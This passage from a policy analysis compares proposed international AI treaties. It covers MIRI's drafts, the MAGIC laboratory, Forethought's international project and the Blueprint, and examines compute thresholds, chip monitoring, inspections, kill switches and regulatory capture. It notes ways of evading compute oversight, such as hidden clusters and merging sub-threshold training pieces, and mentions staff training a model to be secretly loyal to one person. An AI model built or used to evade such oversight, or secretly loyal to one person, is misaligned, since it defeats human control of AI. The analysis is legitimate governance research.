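These limits would mean little if a company could train on chips that nobody knew about, so both drafts cover every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Within 120 days of the treaty's entry into force, each state must find these clusters, bring them into declared sites and submit a register of the chips, which it must update at least every 90 days. Owners keep their chips. A large data center can stay where it is if it accepts monitoring, but the owner of a small cluster may have to move it into a bigger facility and use it remotely.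 States must give two weeks' notice before chips are transferred or moved, and a broken chip counts as a working one until inspectors certify its destruction.

MIRI chose 16 chips so that an undeclared cluster would be too slow to matter. Assuming fast 8-bit arithmetic, it estimates that 16 H100s need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. MIRI expects states to locate a data center with 100,000 chips easily, and one with 10,000 probably as easily. It is unsure about 1,000, and it thinks the search may become quite difficult below 100 chips. The treaty obliges states to find clusters about a sixth of that size.

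Monitors check what the chips at declared sites are doing. They can use cameras, power and network traffic measurements, and on-site inspectors, or rerun a declared job to see whether the result matches. Their main task is to distinguish training from inference (running a finished model for its users), which stays legal for existing models. With 2025 methods, training needs much more data traffic between chips than inference does, so inspectors could require slow network cables that let a cluster run a model but not train a successor. If the monitors still can't be sure, the operator must switch the hardware off.

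Monitors would also follow new chips from the factory to a declared site. Most of those factories are in Taiwan, whose diplomatic position makes signing a treaty difficult. MIRI suggests copying the arrangement for nuclear material, under which Taiwan accepts IAEA inspections through an agreement with the agency and the United States.

The last rule restricts research, because better training methods would steadily weaken a limit on FLOP alone. An international division would classify sensitive research as "controlled", which states must monitor, or "banned", which they must prevent. The September list covers any improvement to frontier training methods that makes AI more capable or more efficient, and any research into kinds of AI other than machine learning. The November list covers only work on better AI chips and work that would bring general-purpose systems significantly closer to superintelligence,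 sharply cut the computation they need or help developers evade monitoring. It exempts applied work such as medical diagnosis.

### ISIA and its council

ISIA's structure comes from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. *If Anyone Builds It* sets out this structure in Article III of the September draft. Each member state has one vote in the Conference of the Parties, which adopts the budget and elects part of the Executive Council. A Technical Secretariat does the daily work under a Director-General, who serves a four-year term, renewable once.

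The Council has fifteen seats. Five belong to the permanent members of the United Nations Security Council, which are the United States, China, Russia, France and the United Kingdom. The Conference fills the other ten for two-year terms, with a fair spread across regions. Most decisions need a simple majority, but appointing or dismissing the Director-General or granting an exception to the training ban takes two thirds. On matters of substance, the Council first seeks consensus and votes if it has none after 24 hours.

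A permanent seat on the Council gives a state much less power than one on the UN Security Council, because it carries no veto. The Council has five permanent and ten elected members, and its quorum is two thirds, or ten. The elected members could therefore meet without any of the permanent ones and carry an ordinary vote with six. The permanent members would surely attend, but eight elected members could still outvote all five. It is hard to imagine the US Senate or the Chinese leadership accepting this for their most valuable industry.

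The article on training does not specify which part of ISIA decides on a particular run. Presumably the Secretariat does, since the Council's listed duties do not include reviewing individual runs. If so, a company's application would go to international civil servants, and its government could complain to the Director-General or the Council about a long delay. Neither draft mentions an appeal by the company.

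In its notes to the September draft, MIRI acknowledges that states may not want to give an international organization this much authority, or may doubt that it would be independent of its strongest members. It describes two alternatives, a treaty that centralizes only the limits and lets states verify one another, and a treaty that begins with the United States and China alone. The November draft adopts much of both.

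### Two governments with a veto

In the November draft, the Executive Council starts with two members, the United States and China, and can add others. It acts only by consensus. A Coalition Technical Body replaces the Secretariat, and either Council member can veto its decisions.

| Power | September draft | November draft |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the limit | The treaty, then ISIA | The treaty, then the technical body, subject to either veto |
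| Deciding on runs from 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | ISIA; silence counts as approval | American and Chinese inspectors, both in writing |
| Exceptions above 10^24 FLOP | Two thirds of the Council | The technical body, subject to either veto |
| Inspecting declared sites | ISIA | States, coordinated by the technical body |
| Stopping a run | ISIA orders it; the state carries it out | The technical body orders it; the state carries it out |
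| Punishing a company | The state | The state |
| Acting against a state in breach | Council majority | American and Chinese consensus |

The two drafts also treat information differently. ISIA must keep what it learns about a declared run confidential unless it finds a violation. The November technical body must pass everything it receives to the American and Chinese governments, so that each country's intelligence service can check compliance. Scher and colleagues think neither government would trust anyone else's analysis, which is probably right. But a Japanese or French developer would have to open its training code to inspectors from the two countries where its strongest competitors are based. The inspectors may not take data or storage devices out of the building, but they can remember ideas they see in the code.

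The November draft is easier to imagine in force because the two countries that would give up the most, the United States and China, also control it. It offers other states less. They can sit in on some meetings if the Council invites them and can recommend amendments, but an amendment takes effect when the United States and China agree on it. The Council's members, however, pay for the regular budget.

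### Challenge inspections

Because monitoring declared sites cannot reveal undeclared ones, both drafts provide for challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to a place where someone suspects a violation. A state can request an inspection, or the international staff can prompt one after studying satellite images, intelligence reports or a whistleblower's tip.

Once the Council approves a visit, the state must open the site within 24 hours. Until then, officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. This is a sensible precaution because three servers of eight H100s each exceed the 16-chip limit and would fit in a van. The inspected state and the state that asked for the visit must both accept the inspectors, so the international staff keeps lists of inspectors approved in advance. A country can receive at most twenty such visits a year unless the Council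 raises the number.

The drafts set different voting rules for approving an inspection. The September draft requires a majority of the Council, or eight of fifteen states, and the accused state cannot block the visit. The November draft requires consensus, so China or the United States could veto an inspection on its own territory, but Brazil could not stop one that both of them supported.

MIRI cites the Chemical Weapons Convention as its model, but the convention's inspection rules are tougher than those in either draft. A challenge inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the Executive Council vote to stop it. No member requested one in the convention's first 25 years, partly because accusing another government is a serious diplomatic act. If states have been that reluctant when the rules favor inspection, a rule that requires eight votes or a rival's consent would probably lead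 to few inspections.

The November veto may matter less than it seems, because a government that blocks a visit to its own data center gives the other strong reason for suspicion. The draft also guarantees both governments the right to keep monitoring by satellite and other remote means. But the Council needs consensus to find that a state has broken the agreement, so the accused power can block that finding too. That leaves Article XII, under which one state may act against a violator without a vote, using force as a last resort.

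### When a large run counts as an attempt at superintelligence

The drafts define superintelligence as an AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could show in advance that a particular training run would produce superintelligence, and few companies would admit to trying to build it. Article II of the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* treaty therefore presumes that AI development is aimed at superintelligence if it breaks the limits on training without ISIA's explicit authorization. The November draft has the same clause, with the technical body in ISIA's place.

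The clause matters because the treaty's harshest measures apply to activities "aimed at" building superintelligence. A government accused of hiding a forbidden run could claim that the model was for customer service. Under the presumption, its accusers would not have to prove what the developers intended, only that the run was too large and that nobody authorized it. Inspectors can establish both from records and hardware.

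Some criminal laws also use presumptions. Singapore's drug law presumes that anyone carrying more than two grams of pure heroin is trafficking in it, but the accused can try to prove otherwise in court. MIRI's clause provides no way to rebut its assumption, so a company that miscounted and finished at 1.1×10^24 FLOP would fall into the same category as a secret military project.

Another provision softens this presumption a little. If a state discovers a training run above the limit, it must stop the run and report it, and training may resume only with ISIA's approval. An approved run is no longer unauthorized, so the presumption seems to lapse, which gives governments a reason to report runs early. The provision does not mention the two-thirds vote that an exception to the ban otherwise needs. Unless negotiators close that gap, a company could start a forbidden run, let its government report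 it and ask for permission to finish.

The wording is also unclear about undeclared runs below the FLOP ceilings. The presumption covers development "in violation of the limits" in the article on training. If "limits" means only the ceilings, an unreported run of 5×10^23 FLOP is an ordinary breach. If it also includes the duty to report, the run is presumed to be an attempt to build superintelligence.

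### What states would still do

The international body would make the licensing decisions, but states would do most of the work of carrying them out. Each government would need laws that make the treaty binding on its companies, and its own police would have to search for hidden chips. MIRI cites the 1998 US statute that applied the Chemical Weapons Convention to American firms. To move privately owned chips into declared sites, the government might also have to use its power to take property for public use, with compensation.

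Each state must also create or designate an agency that explains the research limits to scientists, penalizes violations and provides a secure way to report an accidental discovery. International staff could verify the ban by interviewing researchers, tracking where they work and placing auditors in organizations that used to do AI research. MIRI thinks this is possible because the leading AI companies have only about 5,000 technical staff. It cites a center founded in 1994 that kept Soviet nuclear scientists in peaceful jobs, which suggests paying researchers as well as monitoring them.

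The November draft is less harsh on individuals than the September draft. The September draft would let monitors track researchers' whereabouts as well as their employment, and its notes cite the American atomic secrecy law of 1946, which allowed the death penalty for disclosures with treasonous intent, as a possible template. The November draft removes "whereabouts" and lets a researcher's own government oversee the interviews, and its notes mention only the fines and imprisonment in the 1946 law.

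MIRI's drafts would also require governments to host inspectors permanently. In the United States, the nuclear regulator already stations two resident inspectors at each commercial power plant, and slaughterhouses cannot operate without a federal inspector present. Unlike these inspectors, those under MIRI's drafts often would not work for the government of the country they are in.

Finally, states must protect whistleblowers, offer them and their families asylum, and treat any secrecy agreement that would silence them as void. MIRI added this because nothing in the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty protects informants from their own government. A government running a secret project is unlikely to honor the clause, so its whistleblowers would mainly depend on asylum from other states.

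### Run A and Run B

Run A, at 5×10^23 FLOP, falls in the middle band. Under the September draft, the company gives its government the code and the estimate, the government reports the run, and ISIA has thirty days to respond. ISIA can extend that period any number of times. Training takes a little over a day on the 10,000-chip cluster, so even without an extension, the company could wait 26 times as long for permission as the training takes.

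That short run also makes monitoring during training much less useful. To stop Run A because of what they saw in a saved copy, inspectors would have to test the copy, reach a conclusion and issue the order within hours. On a big cluster, they therefore have to rely almost entirely on the review before training, when there is no model to examine yet. The November procedure suits this better, since inspectors can at least compare the code with the Whitelist. It also lets either government delay the run indefinitely.

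If the company instead used 5×10^23 FLOP to improve a model it already had, the run would be at five times the post-training limit, and the drafts would forbid it.

Run B uses fifty times the permitted maximum, so it would be lawful only under an exception. The drafts mention safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology as possible exceptions, and the Director-General must consider the activity safe. The September draft also requires ten of the fifteen Council votes, while under the November draft the exception must survive both vetoes. The treaty is meant to prevent new general-purpose commercial models, so the company has almost no chance of getting an exception. If it trained the model anyway, the presumption would apply. The company could keep selling its existing models, which is the main concession to industry in either draft.

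### The case for deciding centrally

MIRI's central argument is that licensing cannot make advanced AI safe, because someone would have to judge whether each system is safe before licensing it. Scher and colleagues write that nobody knows how to align advanced AI with human values, "including regulators or an international standards body". If no regulator can make that judgment, adding a second regulator or a better one would not help.

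Under a ban, inspectors check facts, such as how many chips a site has, how long they ran and whether the code uses an unlisted method. Inspectors from hostile governments could agree on those facts even if they never agreed on whether a model was dangerous. But the ban treats every training run above 10^24 FLOP alike, so it blocks all the safe runs as well as the dangerous ones, unless an exception applies.

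The argument for one international rule instead of many national ones is about competition. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A pause by both countries without enforcement elsewhere would last perhaps a couple of years. So a national regulator that refused Run B would gain little time. ControlAI would answer that a country protects itself by refusing, whatever its rivals do. Scher and colleagues think refusing at home is not enough, because superintelligence built anywhere threatens everyone.

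MIRI also expects the central body to build trust. Governments that staff an agency together, see the same reports and watch it handle secrets properly may come to rely on it. This is plausible, though the November draft seems to depend less on such trust, since it gives each superpower a separate verification effort from the first day.

The proposal rests on a high estimate of the danger. Scher and colleagues write that many experts see around a 10 percent chance that AI causes human extinction, and argue that no other industry would be allowed to run such a risk. But in the survey they cite, only 38 percent of the researchers who answered gave at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI outperforms humans at every task. Someone who puts the risk at one in a thousand could still want strict licensing, but would find it harder to justify banning every large training run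 for decades.

### Objections and replies

Scher and colleagues concede that the agreement would mean forgoing useful AI, giving up the American lead, exposing some secrets to inspectors, and hurting industry and financial markets. They then answer objections they expect from readers.

One objection is that the plan could enable authoritarian rule, since it centralizes chips, monitors training and tracks researchers. MIRI replies that the present course is worse, because if a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in history. MIRI adds that governments already inspect nuclear plants and restrict nuclear research, and that safeguards could keep the new powers narrow. The reply is a convincing reason to prefer the plan to an uncontrolled race, but a weaker reason to prefer it to *A Narrow Path* or the Conditional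 AI Safety Treaty, which would also restrain companies without putting two governments over everyone else. It also doesn't address the fact that one of those two governments is already authoritarian.

Another objection is that governments could wait and stop later, when the danger is clearer. Scher and colleagues answer that nobody can reliably predict when a dangerous ability will appear, and that stopping afterward is much harder. Once a model can do serious harm simply by running, inspectors must police inference as well as training, which means examining how people use AI. In August 2025, MIRI thought it was not obvious that using existing models could by itself speed up the path to superintelligence. Models have improved a lot since, so this assumption is probably the most outdated part of both drafts. Their progress strengthens the case for acting soon, but it also means that a treaty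 that mainly controls training now covers less of the problem.

MIRI largely accepts one objection to its proposed research ban. It writes that restricting research is "normally a bad idea" and proposes the ban only because a limit on computation would fail without it. It cites an estimate that the computation needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, ordinary consumer computers would eventually be enough, and governments would have to monitor people's homes or give up enforcing the limit. If the choice is between restricting a few thousand specialists and watching everyone's computer, the research ban is clearly less intrusive. But it is the rule that states would find hardest to verify, because a few researchers with ordinary hardware could break it unnoticed.

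Other critics might find the plan too lenient because it leaves the chips intact. A government that withdrew could start a forbidden training run almost at once, whereas rebuilding might take a decade or more if states had dismantled the chips and the factories. Scher and colleagues reply that they are balancing safety against political drawbacks and that strong monitoring should give enough warning. But on a 10,000-chip cluster, states would have to act on that warning within days to stop a run before it crosses 10^24 FLOP.

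No government would sign such a treaty today, so Scher and colleagues sketch a route to it in six stages, which they call hypothetical. It begins with a joint American and Chinese declaration and a promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Confidential reports and advance notice of major training runs follow, then negotiated limits and trials of the monitoring methods. American and Chinese inspectors would get the power to refuse a company's training run only in the fourth stage.

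## One international laboratory as the only permitted developer

MIRI's drafts would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and let international officials grant exceptions one at a time. Two years earlier, in October 2023, Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis had proposed the same limit with a single permanent exception for the Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), a laboratory that governments would set up by treaty. Companies could not apply for exceptions, so no official would have to decide whether to grant them.

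Hausenloy and colleagues want a monopoly because they think testing a finished model comes too late, since a system might improve quickly during training. They compare AI with biological weapons, which they say governments can control before anyone engineers them. The history makes this doubtful, because several countries had built such weapons before the 1972 convention banned them. Hausenloy and colleagues conclude that officials must watch training constantly and be able to abort it, and that this requires one tightly controlled facility. Other drafts omit that last requirement. MIRI's inspectors and the Conditional AI Safety Treaty's testers would also watch training as it happens, but at many sites.

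### The four properties

MAGIC would be exclusive, safety-focused, highly secure and collectively supported.

The laboratory would be the only permitted developer because member states would order cloud providers to block large training runs by anyone else. Hausenloy and colleagues think governments could do this without new domestic monitoring, because cloud providers already track the size of training runs for business reasons. That would work for companies that rent their chips, but not for Meta, which trains on chips it owns. Google is a cloud provider, so the ban would depend on Google to report its own training runs. In the longer term, members would also control the hardware, perhaps through a directory of advanced chips.

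The laboratory's researchers would aim to build models as safely as possible, however long that took. They would start with models at about the level of GPT-4 and try to make equally capable versions that are provably safe. If they succeeded, they would slowly move on to more capable models; otherwise, they would stop and wait for a breakthrough.

Hausenloy and colleagues admit there is little evidence so far that safer designs work. One of their examples is "cognitive emulation", which imitates human reasoning to keep a system's abilities predictable. Miotti's employer at the time, Conjecture, was developing that approach. Hausenloy and colleagues expect such systems to lose to ordinary ones that use more computing power, so a company that adopted them would fall behind its competitors. This is a large part of the case for allowing only one developer.

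Safety research could also make AI more dangerous. If MAGIC's scientists found a way to get the same abilities from a smaller model, anyone who learned the method could use it to make the largest models much stronger. Hausenloy and colleagues therefore propose vetting findings before sharing them, even with researchers from member countries.

Singapore is a suggested location for the laboratory because it has good relations with both the United States and China. The laboratory's computers would have no internet connection. Scientists would work in separate compartments, submit to background checks and monitoring of their private lives, and face prison for revealing secrets. Non-compete clauses would keep them from similar projects after they left. Hausenloy and colleagues cite the Manhattan Project, which employed about 130,000 people at its peak, as evidence that a big project can keep its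 secrets. However, Soviet spies, including the physicist Klaus Fuchs, worked inside the project, and the first Soviet atomic bomb, tested in 1949, closely copied an American design.

The fourth property, collective support, means that any country could join and share the benefits. Hausenloy and colleagues expect the first results to be scientific, like those of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. These would be easy to share because giving a discovery to one more country costs almost nothing. Later, MAGIC might build general-purpose systems that automate much of the economy. The members would then have to divide profits, and Hausenloy and colleagues require only that the division be equitable.

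Openness to all countries conflicts with secrecy, since each additional nationality on the staff gives another government a chance to place a spy. Hausenloy and colleagues would resolve this by having many countries join the moratorium but few take part in the most advanced research. Many countries would then give up the right to train large models without having any scientists in the laboratory. Hausenloy and colleagues think these countries would still join for the economic benefits and the greater safety, but that depends on the countries trusting the promise about profits.

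### Who would permit the laboratory's own runs

Hausenloy and colleagues do not describe a council, a voting rule or a budget. They say they do not address whether the moratorium is politically feasible or what laws would be needed to enforce it. They imagine the United States and a few other countries first adopting national moratoria, which could become the basis for a treaty. They present MAGIC as one possible solution and think a separate auditing body could work alongside it.

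In *Taking control*, Miotti and Wasil propose that MAGIC set the moratorium threshold and lower it as training methods improve. MAGIC would also maintain a "kill switch", a system for detecting an emergency, alerting officials, and halting training or withdrawing a model from users. Regulators would practice using it in drills, including one in which a government would have OpenAI take ChatGPT offline for a few minutes. Miotti and Wasil hoped that most major AI powers would sign a treaty within twelve months of the November 2023 safety summit, but none did.

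MAGIC could develop powerful systems once its researchers and world leaders had "compelling affirmative evidence" that they could do so safely, so the laboratory would still face a licensing decision. Miotti and Wasil do not explain how the leaders would decide, and no outside body would review the evidence. MAGIC would mainly have to convince itself and the governments paying for it, rather than a regulator as a company would.

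The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress split it up in 1974, partly because critics thought the promoters had too much influence over safety. MAGIC would have a stronger form of the same conflict, since it would set the limit for everyone else and be the only body allowed to exceed it. The Framework Convention avoids some of this conflict by leaving the decision about its joint laboratory to a separate political council.

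### What national regulators would keep

Below the moratorium threshold, the two papers give national regulators different amounts of power. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest a lower "Frontier Threshold", above which a company must accept closer monitoring, strict reporting and regular audits by its own government. They don't mention approval in advance, so a company could start a training run between the two thresholds without its regulator's permission. They give no figure for the lower threshold.

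Miotti and Wasil's plan is stricter. A developer above the lower threshold would have to convince a regulator that the risk of extinction is acceptably low, which amounts to a license. The regulator would usually be national, but MAGIC would have to certify it and would decide how much risk is acceptable. This is jurisdictional certification, as in Trager and colleagues' plan, except that MAGIC would also train models. Below the lower threshold, companies could continue as they do now.

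Miotti's *Time* article *We Can Prevent AI Disaster Like We Prevented Nuclear Catastrophe* compares this division to medical research. Governments ban work on lethal pathogens or confine it to high-security laboratories, while agencies such as the Food and Drug Administration supervise ordinary drug research. The comparison supports strict rules for a small class of experiments, but not a monopoly, because national authorities oversee dozens of maximum-security laboratories.

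The restriction on smallpox virus is a closer precedent. Since the 1980s, the World Health Organization has allowed only two laboratories to keep the live virus, one in the United States and one in Russia, and its experts review the research. But Ken Alibek, a senior official in the Soviet biological weapons program who defected in 1992, said that the Soviet Union had produced smallpox as a weapon. A treaty that names the permitted laboratories would still need inspectors to find any others.

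### If nobody knows how to build it safely

The most direct objection to MAGIC is that a dangerous model would still be dangerous if an international laboratory trained it. Governments would impose the moratorium because nobody knows how to control very advanced AI, and the laboratory wouldn't know either.

Miotti's treaty draft leaves out MAGIC, and one critic of the draft welcomed the omission. The critic argued that if the limit is so low that exceeding it is harmless, countries will want to exceed it for their own important projects. If exceeding it might be disastrous, the same is true when MAGIC exceeds it. The critic added that people can accept a rule with no exceptions, but will resist one that lets somebody else build what they are not allowed to build.

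MIRI takes a similar view. *Why not use international cooperation to build AI safely*, on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* site, argues that with so little knowledge "it doesn't matter who's in charge". MIRI does think humanity should eventually build smarter-than-human AI, but would first invest in making adult humans more intelligent. It also doubts that a laboratory would keep its promise to stop, because it thinks that after several failed tests people go ahead despite their doubts to avoid the embarrassment of another delay. Operators at Chernobyl had failed three times to complete a safety test before the attempt that destroyed the reactor in 1986.

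Defenders can reply that who builds AI systems affects which ones get built and how fast. A company whose competitor is six months behind has a strong reason not to pause when a test looks odd. MAGIC would have no competitor as long as the moratorium held, and Miotti expects this to make adequate safety possible. The same amount of computation could produce an isolated research model at MAGIC or an internet-connected model at a company, and the two are not equally dangerous.

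The dilemma also leaves out training runs that are probably safe but worth doing only with great care. The limit of 10^24 FLOP is low enough that this group is large. Dozens of models had exceeded it by mid-2025, and none had caused a catastrophe. A joint laboratory could learn a lot from models of that size that it could not learn from smaller ones. But the objection becomes stronger as the laboratory's models grow, because at some point nobody will know whether the next one still belongs to this group.

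TAISC addresses this by capping the joint laboratory too. MAGIC has no such cap, only a promise to stop if its researchers cannot prove a model safe. Its members would have paid for the laboratory and would expect profits, so an outside body that could refuse the next training run would be a better safeguard than that promise. With such a body, MAGIC's exemption from the cap seems defensible to anyone who thinks researchers can learn to control advanced AI in stages, but not to anyone who agrees with MIRI that the first serious mistake would kill everyone.

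### A monopoly as a source of power

If the laboratory succeeded, whoever controlled it would control the most powerful technology in the world. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), from the research group Forethought, examines this risk for a single Western project. Its best guess, which it calls very uncertain, is that merging the Western projects would do more harm than good by concentrating power.

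Competing laboratories have the expertise to spot one another's misconduct and a commercial reason to expose it. A single project would have no such rivals, so its staff could more easily train a model to be secretly loyal to one person without outsiders detecting it. Competition also gets new products to customers quickly and cheaply, so a monopoly would probably leave the rest of the world with weaker AI. Forethought suggests letting many companies adapt the project's models and compete to sell them, and barring the project from lobbying or buying media companies. But a government can reverse such rules, and Forethought asks what would stop the project from ignoring them once it was powerful enough.

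MAGIC has some advantages over a single Western project. Its members would include rival governments, which have good reasons to watch one another, and it would start with models no stronger than existing ones. *ai centralization and the one ring*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, calls a single project deeply disempowering for everyone outside it but grants that a large coalition of countries would be better. However, MAGIC would have no comparable competitors anywhere, whereas a single Western project would still have Chinese ones. If only a few members took part in the research, the others would also struggle to check what the laboratory was doing.

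A later note from the same group, Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), is more favorable to an international project and more specific about safeguards. It proposes a coalition modeled on Intelsat, which countries founded in 1964 to run communications satellites together. The founders would be the United States and eight allies, although China could join later. The main benefit would be that a project with no close competitor could slow down or pause for months at the most dangerous stage.

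The founders' leaders would all have access to kill switches in the project's data centers. Each founder would hold an encrypted part of the model's weights, and two thirds of the founders would have to agree before anyone could unlock the full weights. This protects stored copies better than models in use, because a data center has to decrypt the weights to run the model, and half the data centers would be in the United States.

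The voting rules also limit the United States less than they appear to. It would own 52 percent of the shares and could decide most questions alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model, would need two thirds of the votes. But companies could buy shares without getting votes, and if they bought 22 of the 23 percent on offer, the United States would hold exactly two thirds of the remaining votes (52 out of 78). Forethought's summary also requires the agreement of two thirds of the founding members, but the draft treaty text at the end omits this requirement. Under that text, the United States could then make every decision alone.

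The project would also license large training runs. Members would need its approval to train a model above 10^27 FLOP, and would have to let it verify that the model could not do much of the work of AI research. The project would therefore decide which of its potential competitors could train a very large model, and its shareholders would profit from its own models. Unlike MAGIC, it would try to move ahead quickly, with training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt. Forethought accepts that this would speed up AI development in exchange for more control over it. MIRI's objection applies much more strongly to this plan than to MAGIC, which would start small.

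### A joint laboratory without a monopoly

Writers often call proposals for joint laboratories a "CERN for AI", after the European particle physics laboratory. The most important difference between these proposals is whether anyone else may do the same work, which the name doesn't indicate. CERN has no monopoly, and other countries have built their own particle accelerators. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Brundage notes that different design choices could lead to very different outcomes, and he is not sure he wants to keep using the term.

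*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) is closer to the real CERN. (Its lead author is Adrien Abecassis of the Paris Peace Forum, not the Abecassis who co-wrote MIRI's November draft.) The 29-author paper proposes that countries it calls "AI bridge powers" build frontier models together. Each has researchers, data and computing equipment, but not enough to keep up with the United States and China on its own.

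The concern here is more about dependence on foreign AI than about extinction. Abecassis and colleagues estimate that the United States has about 75 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15 percent and the European Union 5 percent. Countries that rely on American or Chinese models could lose access, pay more or expose their data, while countries that avoid them could fall behind economically and militarily.

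The bridge powers would pool computing capacity, talent and data. The computing capacity includes five European "gigafactories" due by 2027, each with more than 100,000 specialized chips. One of these could complete Run B in about twelve days if its chips matched the H100 and worked at half their rated speed. As for talent, 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China, though that count includes people who left for American companies long ago and may not want to return. The data would mostly be the expensive kind that experts label by hand.

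Cost is the main reason to share development. Abecassis and colleagues project that the leading training run will cost about $6.6 billion in 2028, up from about $0.5 billion in 2025, and that the leading cluster will cost about $20.6 billion. They doubt that any bridge power could sustain a frontier program alone. They do not expect the partnership to match American spending, and recommend that it focus on new methods and on reliability, which they think businesses will pay for.

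The Blueprint uses "licensing" to mean that members would license the partnership's finished models, much as a business licenses software. This is only an example, and the founding members could instead release the models openly or let a central body run them. The partnership would not issue permits for training runs, and the plan has no compute threshold or moratorium. The plan therefore doesn't divide approval powers between states and an international body. The partnership would decide on its own training runs, as a company's board does, and each state would remain free to regulate its companies or not.

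The two kinds of joint laboratory are hard to combine. MAGIC's moratorium would make the partnership's models illegal, because a competitive model in 2025 already took several times 10^24 FLOP to train. Under ControlAI's plan, the partnership would need a training license from the country hosting the work, whose regulator might be reviewing a project its own government had paid for.

Defenders of the Blueprint could still see it as a step toward international rules. Abecassis and colleagues expect the partnership to give its members more influence over global AI governance and to encourage responsible practices as laboratories compete for researchers. Forethought's 2026 note lists the threat of an "Airbus for AGI" among the ways allies could push the United States into a shared project. But governments that had spent tens of billions of dollars catching up would have less reason to accept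 a cap that made their investment worthless. Yoshua Bengio co-wrote the Blueprint and signed Bilge's 2023 letter calling for an AI safety treaty, so he seems to think the two aims are compatible.

### Run A and Run B

| | Run A (5×10^23 FLOP) | Run B (5×10^25 FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC, as Hausenloy and colleagues describe it | National monitoring and audits if the run exceeds the lower threshold, which has no figure | Forbidden to the company; only MAGIC may train the model |
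| MAGIC, as Miotti and Wasil describe it | Permission from a MAGIC-certified regulator if the run exceeds the lower threshold | Forbidden to the company; only MAGIC may train the model |
| Forethought's 2026 proposal | No approval needed | No approval needed |
| The Blueprint | No rule | No rule |

Miotti's treaty draft sets the lower threshold at 10^21 FLOP. At that threshold, *Taking control* would require permission for Run A, and the company would have to provide evidence of safety that no developer can yet produce.

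The company could not train Run B's model, and MAGIC would not train it soon either. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took about 2×10^25 FLOP to train, so Run B would use about two and a half times as much compute. MAGIC would first have to produce a provably safe model at GPT-4's level, which its researchers might never manage.

Under the Blueprint, the company could carry out both runs if its home state allowed them, but it might decide not to. Abecassis and colleagues want companies in member states to build on the partnership's models instead of training their own. If those models were good and cheap enough, a company in a member state would have little reason to pay for Run B.

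## Whether national regulators would refuse their own developers

Most of the drafts leave the first decision on a company's training run to a national regulator, even if outsiders later check the regulator's work. They therefore depend on an official being able to refuse the country's leading AI company while the government is counting on that company to beat foreign rivals.

The company may win over the regulator, so that the agency comes to serve the industry it supervises. Economists call this regulatory capture. The government may also overrule the regulator or dismiss its head. In AI, the company and the government usually both press for approval, because the ministers who appoint the regulator also want the investment and the military advantage.

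### A test against Chinese politics

In 2025 a participant in a policy hackathon, hosted by Apart Research and ControlAI itself, red-teamed *A Narrow Path*, looking for ways it would fail if China signed. The full plan calls for regulators with "adequate independence from political decision-making", who could shut down training runs, prosecute individuals, and dissolve companies and auction their assets. The red-team's main finding is that nobody can assume such independence in China, where powerful officials and the firms they support can pressure an agency to underreport some training runs and weaken the tests of others.

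Its cases come from several industries. In energy, it cites China's attempt in the early 2000s to regulate electricity independently. The government set up a separate commission but left control of prices with its planning agency, and in 2013 it folded the commission into the National Energy Administration. In finance, it cites the authorities' decision in November 2020 to halt Ant Group's record share sale two days before trading was due to start. In technology, it cites the retailer Pinduoduo, whose apps exploited weaknesses in Android to collect user data and whose internal oversight bodies were too weak to object. On AI, it quotes a 2025 report that describes enforcement by the two leading Chinese agencies as "selective and uneven".

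The Ant case supports a narrower conclusion than the red-team draws from it. It is good evidence that Chinese financial regulators act when political leaders want them to, but the state also stopped one of its most valuable companies almost overnight. A regulator that takes orders can still refuse developers, as a treaty requires, if the orders come from someone who wants the treaty to work. The electricity case is more worrying because the government created an independent office and then withheld the authority that mattered.

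Even a willing central government has to work through local ones. Between 2013 and 2017, officials in Hebei and Shandong protected their industries by underreporting emissions and disabling air quality monitors, until Beijing sent inspection teams that bypassed them. The red-team exercise predicts that provinces hosting AI companies or cloud computing centers would behave the same way. In another scenario, a laboratory trains several pieces of a model below the compute threshold and merges them after the audit. This is the most speculative part of the exercise, because there is little public evidence that merging would produce a model as capable as one trained in a single large run.

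The red-team would no longer ask for independence but for competence and verifiability, as in China's civil nuclear industry. China's nuclear regulators sit inside ministries led by the Communist Party, yet they work alongside IAEA inspectors. This is a useful precedent, but the IAEA checks that nuclear material stays in civilian use, not whether the regulator was right to license a reactor. Because China is a recognized nuclear-weapon state, the IAEA also inspects only facilities that China has offered.

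The exercise is short, and it uses cases where regulation failed without comparing them with other countries. But according to the exercise, the United States and the leading AI companies may currently be the bigger obstacle, which is a reason to ask the same question about democracies.

### National champions in democracies

Germany's financial regulator, BaFin, had legal powers and trained staff, and it used them against critics of Wirecard, a payments company that Germans had come to see as a national success. After journalists and investors questioned Wirecard's accounts, BaFin banned bets against its shares in February 2019 and then filed a criminal complaint against reporters. Wirecard collapsed in June 2020 with €1.9 billion missing.

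Other regulators routinely refuse domestic companies. The US Food and Drug Administration regularly turns down American drug makers, who revise their applications and reapply. But the agency handles many applicants under a standard written in law, so no single refusal threatens an industry. A regulator supervising five frontier developers, each worth hundreds of billions of dollars, is closer to BaFin's position.

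European governments defended their own AI developers while the AI Act was still being negotiated. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy pushed to replace the Act's binding rules for general-purpose models with self-regulation. France's Mistral and Germany's Aleph Alpha were then Europe's best-known developers of such models. The final law kept binding rules in a lighter form. Since then the European Commission has mostly dealt with American companies, so even a tough record against them would be weak evidence of whether it would block Mistral.

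### What a state could refuse in late 2026

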